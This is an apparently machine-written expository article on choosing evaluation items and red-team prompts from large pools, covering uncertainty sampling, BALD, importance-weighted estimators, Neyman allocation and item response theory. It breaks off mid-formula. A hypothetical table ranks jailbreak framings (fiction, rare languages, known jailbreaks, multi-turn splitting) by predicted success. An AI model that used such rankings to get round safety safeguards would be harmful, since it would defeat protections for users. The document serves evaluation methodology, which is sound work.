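# Active selection of evaluation items and red-team prompts from large pools

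## How items are chosen from a pool, and for what purpose

Active selection of evaluation items means using predictions and the results gathered so far to decide which test to run next on an AI model. Evaluators use it when they have far more tests than they can run or grade. The tests form a pool, which is a fixed, finite set of candidate items. An item may be a question, a prompt, or an attack applied to a request. The model under test responds to the items, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether each response counts as correct or as a failure. The budget is the number of items the evaluator may run or grade.

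Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to estimate full-pool results from budgets such as 70 graded answers. Their pools ranged from 198 graduate-level science questions to 12,032 questions across many subjects. They see evaluation becoming more expensive because newer models use much more computation on each input, especially when they reason at length or act through many steps, and because specialised questions often need an expert to grade them. These costs recur because developers evaluate during training, at each release and after deployment.

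An evaluator does not always have to pay for both running the model and grading its responses. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers the case where correct answers are missing and expensive to obtain, so an evaluator with N questions can pay for the answers to only M of them. It also describes a case where the answers already exist and the evaluator wants to run the model fewer times, as is usual with a published benchmark. A red team, which tries to provoke harmful responses, tends to pay for both running and grading, since nobody can grade a response before the model has produced it.

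Random sampling works poorly when the budget is small and the items of interest are rare. Lewis and Gale (1994) gave the standard illustration in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*: if one text in a thousand belongs to a class and the budget covers 500 texts, a random sample will usually contain no member of the class. The chance of drawing none is about 61 per cent. The same calculation applies to a pool in which one prompt in a thousand makes a model misbehave.

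### The pool-based loop

Most active methods run some version of the following loop.

1. The evaluator fits a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts how the model under test will do on items not yet run. The data for it may come from a few randomly chosen items, or from reference models, which are earlier models whose results on the pool the evaluator already has.
2. An acquisition function gives every remaining item a score for how useful it would be to run next.
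3. The evaluator runs the item with the highest score, and the judge grades the response.
4. The new result joins the data, the evaluator refits the surrogate, and the scoring starts again. The loop ends when the budget runs out.

In practice, nearly every step differs from this. Lewis and Gale labelled four texts per round, because scoring the whole pool takes time. They began each run with three known members of the class, and when those three were unrepresentative, the loop took a long time to find more. Berrada and colleagues built the surrogate once, by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and never refitted it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size, and in most of their settings the resulting estimates were still more accurate than those from random selection.

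In the third step, the evaluator can either take the top-scoring item or draw one at random with probability proportional to its score. With a random draw, every item has a known chance of selection, so the evaluator can use importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. If the evaluator always takes the top item, most of the pool has no chance of selection, and no weighting can make the graded items represent the rest. A score for the whole pool must then come from the surrogate's predictions. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses random draws with importance weights. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the surrogate's predicted losses over every item in the pool.

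### Three acquisition functions

Uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale named, is the simplest rule. Suppose the surrogate gives an item a failure probability p. The entropy of the outcome is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which, with logarithms to base 2, is one bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Uncertainty sampling runs the item whose outcome is hardest to call. A common variant uses the margin, p₁ − p₂, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest outcomes, and runs the item with the smallest gap. For a pass-or-fail item the two versions give the same order. They can disagree on a question with four or five possible answers.

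BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. It needs a surrogate that holds a range of plausible parameter settings θ, each with its own prediction for the outcome y of item x, given the data D so far:

BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ].

The expression equals the amount by which the result on x should reduce uncertainty about θ, on average. BALD selects the item on which the plausible settings disagree most while each makes a firm prediction. Uncertainty sampling scores two items equally if both have p = 0.5, but their BALD scores can differ. If every setting puts the first item at 0.5, its BALD score is zero, because the result cannot favour one setting over another. If half the settings put the second at 0.05 and the other half at 0.95, its score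 is about 0.71 bits. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) found in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD can do worse than random selection on large, messy pools.

Expected improvement belongs to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest value of a function when each evaluation is expensive. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the rule to work by Močkus in 1975 and its popularity to a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues. Let b be the highest value found so far, and let the surrogate predict the value f(x) as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

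EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − b, 0)] = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density; the closed form is the one in *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025). Expected improvement runs the item that should, on average, beat the best result so far by the most. Say a judge scores harm from 0 to 1 and the worst response to date scored 0.7. An item predicted at 0.6 with σ = 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.0004. An item predicted lower, at 0.5, but with σ = 0.3, has about 0.045, roughly a hundred times as much, because a large surprise is possible there. The rule needs a graded outcome of this sort. On a bare pass-or-fail scale it has nothing left to improve after the first failure.

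### From training models to testing them

Uncertainty sampling and BALD both come from active learning, where the purpose is to train a model on as few labelled examples as possible. Lewis and Gale had 319,463 newswire headlines to train on and labelled 999 of them per run. For headlines about box-office takings, uncertainty sampling produced a classifier with an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.70, compared with 0.65 from training on every headline. It is suspicious that a small sample did better than the full set, and they attributed this to a flaw in how their method handled large training sets, probably in its choice of features. They also noted that someone labelling texts would want to know how good the classifier has become, and that new methods would be needed to estimate this from a non-random sample.

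Active selection for testing received little attention for a long time. In *Active Testing*, Kossen and colleagues argued that evaluators could not just reuse the rules of active learning. Items with the least certain outcomes tend to be harder than average, so the raw error rate on them makes the model look worse than it is. Different kinds of uncertainty also matter for testing and training. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, for no reason that a surrogate could learn to predict, the prompt is nearly useless for training, and BALD gives it a low score by design. But those failures are still part of the failure rate that testing is meant to measure, so leaving them out would distort it.

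Kossen and colleagues compared BALD's quantity with plain entropy as a guide to which images to label when evaluating a classifier of clothing images. Entropy gave the more accurate estimate of the classifier's loss. This result covers one classifier on one dataset, but the reason for it is general. Kossen and colleagues note in *Active Surrogate Estimators* that neither the loss function nor the model under test appears in the BALD formula. BALD measures how much an evaluator would learn about the surrogate by labeling an item, but evaluators usually care about the surrogate only as a means to something else.

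### What the evaluator wants to know

That something else comes in three main forms. An evaluator may want to estimate a score, usually the average loss over the pool,

R = (1/N) Σ loss(item i),

and will judge a selection method by how close its estimate comes to the figure that the full pool would have given. Errors in either direction count equally, and an item is useful insofar as it shrinks them.

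Other evaluators want to rank models, or to measure where one model stands among others. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) aims only to find the best of many language models for a given pool. Its method keeps a running probability that each candidate is the best. For each query, it multiplies the similarity of each pair of candidates' answers by both candidates' probabilities and adds up the results. The query with the lowest total goes to the annotator. A query that the leading models all answer alike gets a high total, since grading it would not help tell them apart. On all 23 datasets tested, the method needed fewer annotations than the strongest alternative, by as much as 81.8 per cent. It reduces only the grading, because it needs every candidate's answer to every query before it can begin. Because it favours queries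 on which the leading models disagree, a model's average score on the chosen queries may be a poor estimate of its average on the whole pool.

A red team often wants to find failures that developers can fix, preferably severe ones of different kinds, rather than to produce a score or a ranking. The closest method in Lewis and Gale's work is a rule they called relevance sampling, which selects for labeling the texts that the current classifier rates most likely to belong to the class. They thought it reasonable for a user who cares more about seeing relevant texts than about ending up with a good classifier. They also warned that it tends to select redundant examples, and a red team might similarly collect ten rewordings of one attack.

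A hypothetical pool of five prompts, from which the evaluator can run only one, shows how much the choice of prompt depends on the purpose. Under the surrogate, the model under test is equally likely to behave like a cautious reference model or like a permissive one. The predicted failure probability in the table is the average over these two cases, and the uncertainty is the distance from that average to either one. Prompt C, for example, has a failure probability of 0.02 if the model is cautious and 0.28 if it is permissive.

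| Prompt | Predicted failure probability p | Uncertainty | Variance of the outcome, p(1 − p) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt request for a dangerous recipe | 0.05 | ±0.02 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| B: the request framed as fiction | 0.50 | ±0.03 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| C: the request in a rarely used language | 0.15 | ±0.13 | 0.13 | 0.111 |
| D: the request inside a well-known jailbreak | 0.90 | ±0.04 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
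| E: the request spread over several turns | 0.75 | ±0.05 | 0.19 | 0.010 |

B is the best prompt to run for an evaluator who wants to estimate the number of failures in the pool and will use the surrogate's predictions for the other four prompts. B is equally likely to produce a failure or not, so it adds the most uncertainty to the total. Running it is expected to cut the variance of the predicted count from 0.75 to 0.49. No other prompt is expected to reduce the variance as much, even after accounting for what each result implies about the remaining prompts.

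C is the prompt to run for judging whether the model under test is more like its cautious or its permissive predecessor. B is nearly useless for this because the two predecessors fail on it about equally often. C will probably produce no failure, but a permissive model is fourteen times as likely to fail on it as a cautious one, so a failure would raise the probability that the model is permissive from 50 to 93 per cent.

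A red team with one attempt runs D. With two attempts, it runs D and E and should expect about 83 per cent of them to succeed, compared with a predicted failure rate of 47 per cent across the pool.

*Active Testing*, by Kossen and colleagues, derives weighted random draws in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its expected loss. D would therefore be drawn first more often than B (38 per cent of the time, against 21). The evaluator then has to give D less weight in the average to compensate, which a red team has no reason to do. So even when a prompt suits both purposes, its result is used differently for each. An item can be called the "most informative" in the pool only for a stated purpose.

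Evaluators can spend their budget on items chosen in four ways: they can draw items with unequal probabilities and correct for this afterwards, pick each question based on earlier models' answers, search directly for failures, or select items at random. Advocates of these methods disagree about whether a targeted search can yield a failure rate at all. They also disagree about what happens when selection is adversarial, and when the pool does not represent the distribution of interest, meaning the mix of inputs the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.

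## The case for unequal random selection with correction

Active testing draws items at random but favours promising ones, then uses importance weights to correct the score. An item that was three times as likely to be selected as it would be in an even draw counts a third as much. If the surrogate predicts well, the corrected score tends to be closer to the full-pool score than one from an evenly drawn sample of the same size. If it predicts badly, the corrected score is still right on average over many runs, but any single run may be further off.

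If a model fails on half of the 100 risky prompts in a pool of 1,000 and on 1 per cent of the other 900, its true failure rate is (100 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.01)/1,000, or 5.9 per cent. Suppose the evaluator can make only 100 runs and draws prompts with equal probability and with replacement, so the same prompt may come up twice. The estimate then has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth if the sampling were repeated) of √(0.059 × 0.941/100), about 2.4 percentage points. An estimate of 3.5 or 8.3 per cent would be unsurprising.

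### Why the plain average is wrong

Suppose a surrogate has sorted the prompts correctly, and the evaluator spends 36 runs on risky prompts and 64 on easy ones. The evaluator should expect 18 failures from the first group and 0.64 from the second. The plain average is about 18.6 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and a larger budget split the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

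In general, if item i has probability qᵢ of selection and loss ℓᵢ, the plain average has the expected value Σ qᵢℓᵢ. Its bias is

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − R = N · Cov(q, ℓ),

where R is the average loss over the pool of N items and the covariance runs over the pool. The bias disappears only if an item's chance of selection has nothing to do with its loss. A good surrogate makes the two strongly related, so the bias grows as the surrogate improves.

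In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth found that the same bias in active learning hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks by counteracting overfitting. Kossen and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* that testing has no such benefit, because the evaluator is not fitting the model under test.

### Weighting the draws

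With replacement, the correction takes one line. The evaluator divides each observed loss by N times its probability of selection and averages the M results:

R̂ = (1/M) Σ ℓ/(N q).

A single term has the expected value Σ qᵢ · ℓᵢ/(N qᵢ) = R, because the probabilities cancel. This holds as long as every item that might fail has some chance of selection. The factor 1/(N qᵢ) is the importance weight. In the example, risky prompts make up 10 per cent of the pool but 36 per cent of the runs, so each has a weight of 0.10/0.36, about 0.28. Each easy prompt has a weight of 0.90/0.64, about 1.41. A hundred runs should produce 18 failures on risky prompts and 0.64 on easy ones, so the expected weighted total is 18 × 0.28 + 0.64 × 1.41, or about 5.9 failures per hundred runs.

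Evaluators rarely want to grade the same item twice, and drawing without replacement complicates the weights, since the probabilities have to change as the pool empties. Farquhar and colleagues solved this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. One way to derive it starts from a single step. Before draw m, the evaluator already has the losses of m − 1 items and lacks only the sum of the rest. One weighted draw estimates that sum, so

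Aₘ = (1/N) · [sum of the m − 1 losses already observed + ℓₘ/qₘ]

is an unbiased estimate of R, however much qₘ depends on earlier results. LURE averages A₁ to A_M and gives Aₘ a weight of N(N − M)/((N − m)(N − m + 1)). These weights average to one, and they grow with m because later estimates contain more observed losses. Collecting the terms for each graded item gives

R̂_LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

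The formula behaves sensibly in two special cases. Under even sampling, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), every vₘ is 1, and the estimate is the plain average. If the budget covers the whole pool, so that M equals N, every vₘ is again 1 and the estimate is exact.

### Which probabilities give the smallest error

The weighted estimate is unbiased for any choice of probabilities, so the choice matters only for its variance. For a single draw with replacement, the variance is

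Σ E[ℓᵢ²]/(N² qᵢ) − R².

Only the first term depends on the proposal distribution q, the set of unequal probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that term is at least (Σ √E[ℓᵢ²])²/N², with equality when qᵢ is proportional to √E[ℓᵢ²], the square root of the expected squared loss.

If the surrogate could predict every loss exactly, the rule would draw each item with probability proportional to its loss. Every weighted draw would then equal R, so one graded item would give the full-pool score. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this by giving their sampler the true losses. This is not possible in practice because it requires knowing every loss in advance.

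Papers differ on which rule to use when the loss is uncertain. *Active Testing* and the work on language models by Berrada and colleagues use the expected loss, E[ℓᵢ]. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the root of the expected squared loss, which they consider the better approximation. They attribute this rule to *Active Testing*, but that paper's formula uses the plain expected loss. The two rules nearly agree when the surrogate predicts each loss closely. For a pass-or-fail item with failure probability p, they become p and √p, which differ by a large factor when p is small.

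The difference determines whether the example shows any gain. Drawing in proportion to p sends 85 per cent of the runs to risky prompts. When one of the rare failures on an easy prompt turns up, it carries a weight of 5.9, and the variance from these heavily weighted results cancels the whole benefit. The same happens in any pass-or-fail pool where every item has some chance of failing, because with q proportional to p, the first term of the variance equals R, the same as under even sampling. Kossen and colleagues did report gains for accuracy, which is a pass-or-fail measure. It probably helped that they never let an item's probability fall below a fifth of its even share, which keeps the weights from becoming very large.

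In Neyman allocation, the evaluator sorts the pool into groups, called strata, and fixes the number of runs mₕ for each one. Every item within a stratum has the same chance of being drawn. The estimate is the sum of the stratum averages, each weighted by the stratum's share of the pool. If items are drawn with replacement, its variance is Σ (Nₕ/N)² σₕ²/mₕ, where Nₕ is the size of stratum h and σₕ is the standard deviation of the loss within it. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when mₕ is proportional to Nₕσₕ. This product is 100 × 0.5 = 50 for the risky prompts and 900 × 0.0995 = 89.5 for the easy ones, which gives the 36 and 64 runs used above.

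| How the evaluator draws 100 runs | Share spent on risky prompts | Expected plain average | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 10% | 5.9% | 2.4 points |
| In proportion to p | 85% | 42.5% | 2.4 points |
| In proportion to √p | 44% | 22.6% | 1.5 points |
| Neyman allocation | 36% | 18.6% | 1.4 points |

Sampling every prompt with equal probability would take about 285 runs to match the standard error of 1.4 points. Part of the gain comes from fixing the number of runs in each group. A fixed split of 10 risky and 90 easy prompts, in line with their shares of the pool, reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Moving runs towards the risky prompts reduces it further, to 1.4 points.

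### Filling in the predicted losses

In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen and colleagues criticize the weights they had relied on earlier because an item's weight depends on the surrogate as it stood when the evaluator drew the item. Early weights come from a surrogate that has seen few results, and they stay in the estimate permanently. Weighting also forces the evaluator to draw at random even when one item is plainly the most useful.

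Their alternative averages the surrogate's predicted losses, so the graded items serve only to improve the surrogate, and the evaluator can always take the top-scoring item. To score items, they designed a variant of BALD that multiplies its terms by the loss. An item scores highly if plausible settings of the surrogate give different predictions for it and the difference matters to the final score. On image classifiers, the method was more accurate than LURE.

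Surrogate estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased. Suppose that in the 1,000-prompt pool the surrogate predicts that easy prompts never fail. The estimate is then 5.0 per cent, and it stays there until the evaluator runs an easy prompt that fails. If the selection rule favours risky prompts, that may not happen within the budget. Berrada and colleagues found that surrogate estimates were usually much less accurate than LURE when the surrogate took little compute and was fixed. With a fixed surrogate, new labels do not change the estimate.

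It is possible to use the predictions and still correct them. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do this by taking a second, cheap model that supplies a predicted loss ℓ̃ᵢ for every item, with pool average R̃. They then apply the LURE weights to

ℓᵢ − λ(ℓ̃ᵢ − R̃)

in place of ℓᵢ. The term in brackets averages to zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the subtraction cannot bias the score. It removes the part of the variation that the predictions explain. For given selection probabilities and the best choice of λ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its LURE value, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction term. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of the variance. A λ more than twice the best value makes matters worse than no subtraction, and the best value has to be guessed or estimated during the run. Estimating it brings back a small bias, which fades as labels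 accumulate.

The subtraction also changes which items are worth drawing. An item with a large but predictable loss adds little, so the optimal probability of drawing an item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared residual. With 500 labels per run and 1,000 runs per dataset, this method had a lower median squared error than random selection, LURE and surrogate estimates on four tabular regression datasets. The same was true on two image datasets, except that one setting of λ only matched random selection on one of them. Surrogate estimates were sometimes more accurate at the smallest budgets. The subtraction also works when items are drawn with equal probability, but in these tests it was less accurate than with active selection. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues did not test any language models.

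### Cheap surrogates for language models

The best surrogates for image classifiers in *Active Testing* were groups of separately trained networks. With them, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on two datasets, and about half as many on a harder dataset with 100 classes. Training several language models just to guide a test would usually cost more than the labels.

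Berrada and colleagues therefore used the fixed, prompted surrogates already described. They evaluated Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification datasets, including film reviews and hate speech. Across all settings and budgets of 1 to 400 labels, the median reduction in estimation error was 32 per cent compared with random selection. The estimates remained accurate when the selection probabilities came from the surrogate's own entropy, which meant the evaluator had to run the model under test only on the selected questions. If the correct answers already exist and the aim is to run the model less often, the evaluator can instead calculate the probabilities from the surrogate's loss on those answers. This method beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

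In all of these tests the model's answer was a single label. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) addresses question answering, where the options differ between questions and confidence is hard to compare across them. The method turns each multiple-choice question into a statement based on the second most probable option, then uses Llama 3.1 8B to classify it as true or false. If p is the probability the model gives to "true", the most successful rule draws questions in proportion to −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p). The paper describes this rule as a guard against misplaced confidence, but the printed formula gives the highest scores to the most confident answers: 2.31 at 99 per cent confidence and 0.69 for a toss-up. The formula makes better sense as an expected loss. If a surrogate gives "true" and "false" equal probability, the expected loss is highest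 where the model under test is most confident.

On two medical datasets and one of school science questions, this rule lowered the squared error by 39.6 per cent compared with random selection, averaged over datasets and budgets. It was the best of nine rules tested, seven of which did worse than random selection overall. The reported gain comes from the same data used to pick the best rule, so it may well be smaller on a new dataset.

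Liu and colleagues abandoned individual weights for models that write free text. They first tried LURE with two kinds of uncertainty, but neither version beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Uncertainty measured word by word rises when a model phrases the same answer in different ways. Measuring uncertainty over meanings avoids this problem, but the questions that were hard for the surrogate still differed from those that were hard for the model under test, and the weights magnified each difference.

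Their method has a smaller model answer every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest fall into four more according to how much the answers vary. The number of labels for each stratum follows Neyman's rule, with √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75 in place of the unknown standard deviation, where pₕ is the average level of agreement among the ten answers. The added constant makes the rule cautious. Because the square root can't exceed 0.5, no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as any other, apart from rounding.

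The gains are modest. With GPT-5.4 under test and its smaller Nano version as the surrogate, 22 labels on graduate-level science questions were as good as 30 random ones. The average saving over four benchmarks was 22.9 per cent. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, the method's squared error was 83.7 per cent of that from even sampling. Using the true standard deviations would have lowered it only to 82.8 per cent, so most of the remaining variation lies within the strata, and better allocation cannot remove it.

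### Valid intervals under adaptive selection

A corrected score is more useful if the evaluator can also estimate its error. The textbook standard error is enough for independent draws, but under adaptive selection each result changes the next set of probabilities, so the draws depend on one another. Berrada and colleagues estimated the error of a single run by resampling its weighted losses. Their nominal 95 per cent intervals for that error contained the true value 88 per cent of the time, rising to about 94 per cent in most cases after 100 labels. However, the resampling does not account for the dependence between draws, and no theory guarantees that it will work elsewhere.

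Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, provide such a theory. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, estimates a model's accuracy θ on a fixed pool. At draw t it combines the two ideas above:

φₜ = (1/N) Σ p̂ⱼ + (zₜ − p̂ₜ)/(N qₜ).

The first part averages the predicted chance of a correct answer over the whole pool. The second part corrects that average using the weighted prediction error on the question drawn, where zₜ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Given everything that happened before draw t, the expected value of φₜ is exactly θ, even if the predictions are poor. Each error φₜ − θ therefore has mean zero given the earlier errors, so the errors form a martingale difference sequence. A central limit theorem for averages of such sequences justifies the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors when the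 budget is large.

The evaluator must fix the predictions and probabilities for each draw before seeing its result, and no question's probability may come too close to zero. The proof also requires drawing with replacement, and Wu and colleagues warn that improvised versions without replacement can produce intervals that miss the true value too often. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for draws without replacement, using the LURE weights. Both results hold only in the limit of large budgets. When Wu and colleagues tried a standard inequality that holds at any budget, the 95 per cent interval for 1,200 questions extended 1.57 in each direction on a scale from 0 to 1.

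The predictions come from a factor model. Each earlier model has a short list of numbers uᵢ describing its abilities, each question has a list vⱼ describing the abilities it requires, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of their product uᵢ·vⱼ. A new model starts with the average of the earlier models' lists, and its list is updated after every answer. The drawing probabilities at first favour questions that would reveal most about the abilities that affect the new model's score. They then shift towards √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the predicted chance of a correct answer. This is the square root of the expected squared residual for a pass-or-fail item. A small share of the probability, typically 5 per cent, is always spread across the whole pool.

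Wu and colleagues collected the answers of about 4,400 models to about 21,500 questions from a public leaderboard. They used the older half of the models as history and tested the method on the newer half, with 100 repetitions per model and budgets from 2.5 to 25 per cent of the questions. With complete history, the effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling. On one suite, 1,500 questions gave as narrow an interval as about 7,500 uniformly sampled questions would have. Coverage stayed close to 95 per cent regardless of how new or accurate the model was.

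The fivefold figure may overstate the gain. Their uniform baseline includes each question by an independent coin flip and divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size. Its variance is proportional to θ, the share of questions the model answers correctly, while that of an ordinary random sample of fixed size is proportional to θ(1 − θ). If the fivefold gain was measured against the coin-flip baseline, it would be only threefold against an ordinary sample for a model that answers 40 per cent of the questions correctly. The gain was 1.8 to 2.4 times against the best of several stronger baselines, which they picked after seeing the results.

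Much of the advantage depends on having earlier answers. When only 0.1 per cent of them were available, a small gain over the best baseline remained at most budgets but disappeared at the two largest. On a science benchmark with no earlier answers of its own, predictions carried over from another benchmark gave at most 1.32 times the effective sample size of uniform sampling. The last column below puts the language-model results on one scale, using the fact that the squared error of random sampling is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size.

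| Method | Information behind the selection | Reported gain over even sampling | Approximate gain in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | One prompted surrogate | Error 32% lower | 1.5 times, if the error is squared |
| Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues | The model's own true-or-false confidence | Squared error 39.6% lower | 1.7 times |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten answers from a smaller model | 22.9% fewer labels | 1.3 times |
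| Wu and colleagues, no history for the benchmark | Predictions from another benchmark | Up to 1.32 times the sample size | 1.3 times |
| Wu and colleagues, complete history | Answers of about 2,200 earlier models | 4 to 5 times the sample size | 4 to 5 times |

The pools and models differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little. Using one surrogate, or a model's own confidence, seems to help as much as increasing the sample size by 30 to 70 per cent, while using thousands of earlier models' answers to the same questions is equivalent to several times that increase. Every row's estimate is for the pool itself, which may or may not match real use.

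### When a poor surrogate makes the error larger

For a pass-or-fail score and draws with replacement, weighted sampling has higher variance than even sampling exactly when the average importance weight of the failures in the pool exceeds one. This happens when failures tend to be among the items that the surrogate predicted to be safe.

If the surrogate in the 1,000-prompt example labels 20 of the risky prompts as easy and 20 easy prompts as risky, the standard error of even sampling stays at 2.4 points. The standard error of Neyman allocation, still with 36 and 64 runs, rises from 1.4 to 1.8 points, and that of drawing in proportion to √p rises from 1.5 to 1.9. Drawing in proportion to p relies most on the surrogate and is hurt most by its errors, with a standard error that rises to 3.3 points, well above even sampling. If the surrogate misses 50 of the 100 risky prompts, the standard errors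 become 2.3 points for Neyman allocation, 2.4 for √p and 4.4 for p.

This happens in real tests too. Kossen and colleagues trained an image classifier on only 250 pictures of clothing and found that selection guided by the classifier's own entropy did worse than random selection. A random forest, a simple surrogate of a different type, gave the best results of all the surrogates tried. It was hardly more accurate than the classifier, but it made different mistakes, so it could reveal errors the classifier was confident about. In the image tests by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, random selection did better than LURE, probably because the surrogate tracked the losses poorly.

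Wrong answer keys can have the same effect. The method of Berrada and colleagues did badly on film reviews when a 70-billion-parameter model was its own surrogate. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75 per cent had the wrong label. The model had presumably classified many of these reviews correctly and with confidence, so the surrogate predicted a tiny loss and they had little chance of selection. Any that were selected therefore counted heavily. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed the high-loss reviews. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked well even without this.

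Evaluators can limit the damage by setting a minimum probability for every item, choosing a surrogate from a different family, or using strata, within which no single item can have an extreme weight. But they cannot count on noticing the problem during the run. In the example with 20 missed prompts and draws in proportion to p, about 73 per cent of runs contain no failure from the supposedly easy group, and this share rises when such failures are rarer. A typical run without one gives an estimate of 4.0 per cent with an apparent standard error of 0.6 points, and its 95 per cent interval, from 2.9 to 5.1 per cent, excludes the true rate of 5.9 per cent.

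## The case for choosing each next question from earlier models' answers

Examiners often choose a person's next question based on their earlier answers. In a computerised adaptive test, for example, a candidate gets a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Evaluators can test an AI model in the same way if enough reference models have already answered the questions in the pool, because those results show how hard each question is. If a question is far too easy or far too hard for the model under test, the outcome is predictable, so running it adds little information.

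Wu and colleagues used earlier models' results to set the probabilities of random draws. Most adaptive tests instead pick the most informative question, so they have to calculate the score using a statistical model of how answers depend on ability and the question.

### Ability, difficulty and information

That statistical model comes from item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that places test takers and questions on one scale. A test taker has an ability θ, a question has a difficulty b, and the gap between them determines the chance of a correct answer. In the Rasch model, the simplest version, that chance is

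p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A language model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Its chance is 88 per cent on a question two units easier and 12 per cent on one two units harder. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A question with a larger a separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply. With a = 2, the chance of a correct answer rises from 12 to 88 per cent over two units of ability. With a = 1, the same rise takes four units. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance to account for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

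Before testing a new model, evaluators calibrate the pool by finding the abilities and question parameters that best fit a table of the reference models' right and wrong answers. This produces a calibrated bank, in which every question has an estimated difficulty. The fit usually assumes that ability is a single number and that, for a model of given ability, getting one question right doesn't change the probability of getting another right.

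Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted all three versions to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets. The extra parameters did not improve the predictions, probably because there were too few language models to estimate them well, so the team kept the Rasch model. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the two-parameter model to safety tests by counting a safe response as correct.

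Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow the estimate of ability. It is p(1 − p) in the Rasch model and a²p(1 − p) in the two-parameter model. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information).

In the Rasch model, a question whose difficulty matches the evaluated model's ability has a 0.5 probability of being answered correctly and provides information of 0.25. A question two units too easy has a probability of 0.88 and provides only about 0.105. Fifty matched questions therefore provide total information of 12.5, for a standard error of 0.28. An evaluator would need about 119 questions that are two units too easy, or two units too hard, to get the same precision.

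Since p(1 − p) is highest where the outcome is hardest to predict, choosing by Fisher information in the Rasch model amounts to uncertainty sampling. When questions also differ in discrimination (a), a question with a more predictable outcome can be more informative. A question with a = 2 that is one unit too easy provides about 0.42 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly matched question with a = 1.

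### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test is a version of the pool-based loop that uses the item response model as the surrogate and Fisher information as the acquisition function. The evaluator starts with a provisional ability estimate, usually zero (the middle of the scale), and updates it after every answer. The test can end before the budget runs out if the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose the evaluator uses the Rasch model and assumes beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. A correct answer to a question of difficulty 0 raises the most probable ability to 0.40, so the next question should have a difficulty of 0.40. If the tested model answers that one correctly too, the estimate rises to 0.74. Otherwise, it falls to 0.07. The steps become smaller as answers accumulate.

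### Why the pass rate is not the score

With questions matched like this, nearly every model gets about half of them right, whatever its ability. For example, a pool of 1,000 questions might have 600 of difficulty −2, 300 of difficulty 0 and 100 of difficulty 2. Under the Rasch model, a language model of ability 0 would answer 69 per cent of the pool correctly and one of ability 2 would answer 90 per cent. If each answered 50 matched questions instead, both would get about 25 right.

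Truong and colleagues showed the problem with real answers by drawing 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions from each dataset. The Rasch model gave roughly the same ability estimate for both kinds, while the plain average was often far from its full-dataset value. They also used results on 50 questions to predict which of 50 others a model would get right. The Rasch model scored 0.78 and the plain average scored 0.5, the same as guessing. This comparison is less informative because the plain average predicts the same chance of a correct answer for every question, so it could hardly have scored higher.

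To recover the benchmark score, the evaluator adds the answers actually observed to the predicted chances for all the other questions:

score = (1/N) · [Σ yᵢ over answered questions + Σ p̂ᵢ over unanswered questions],

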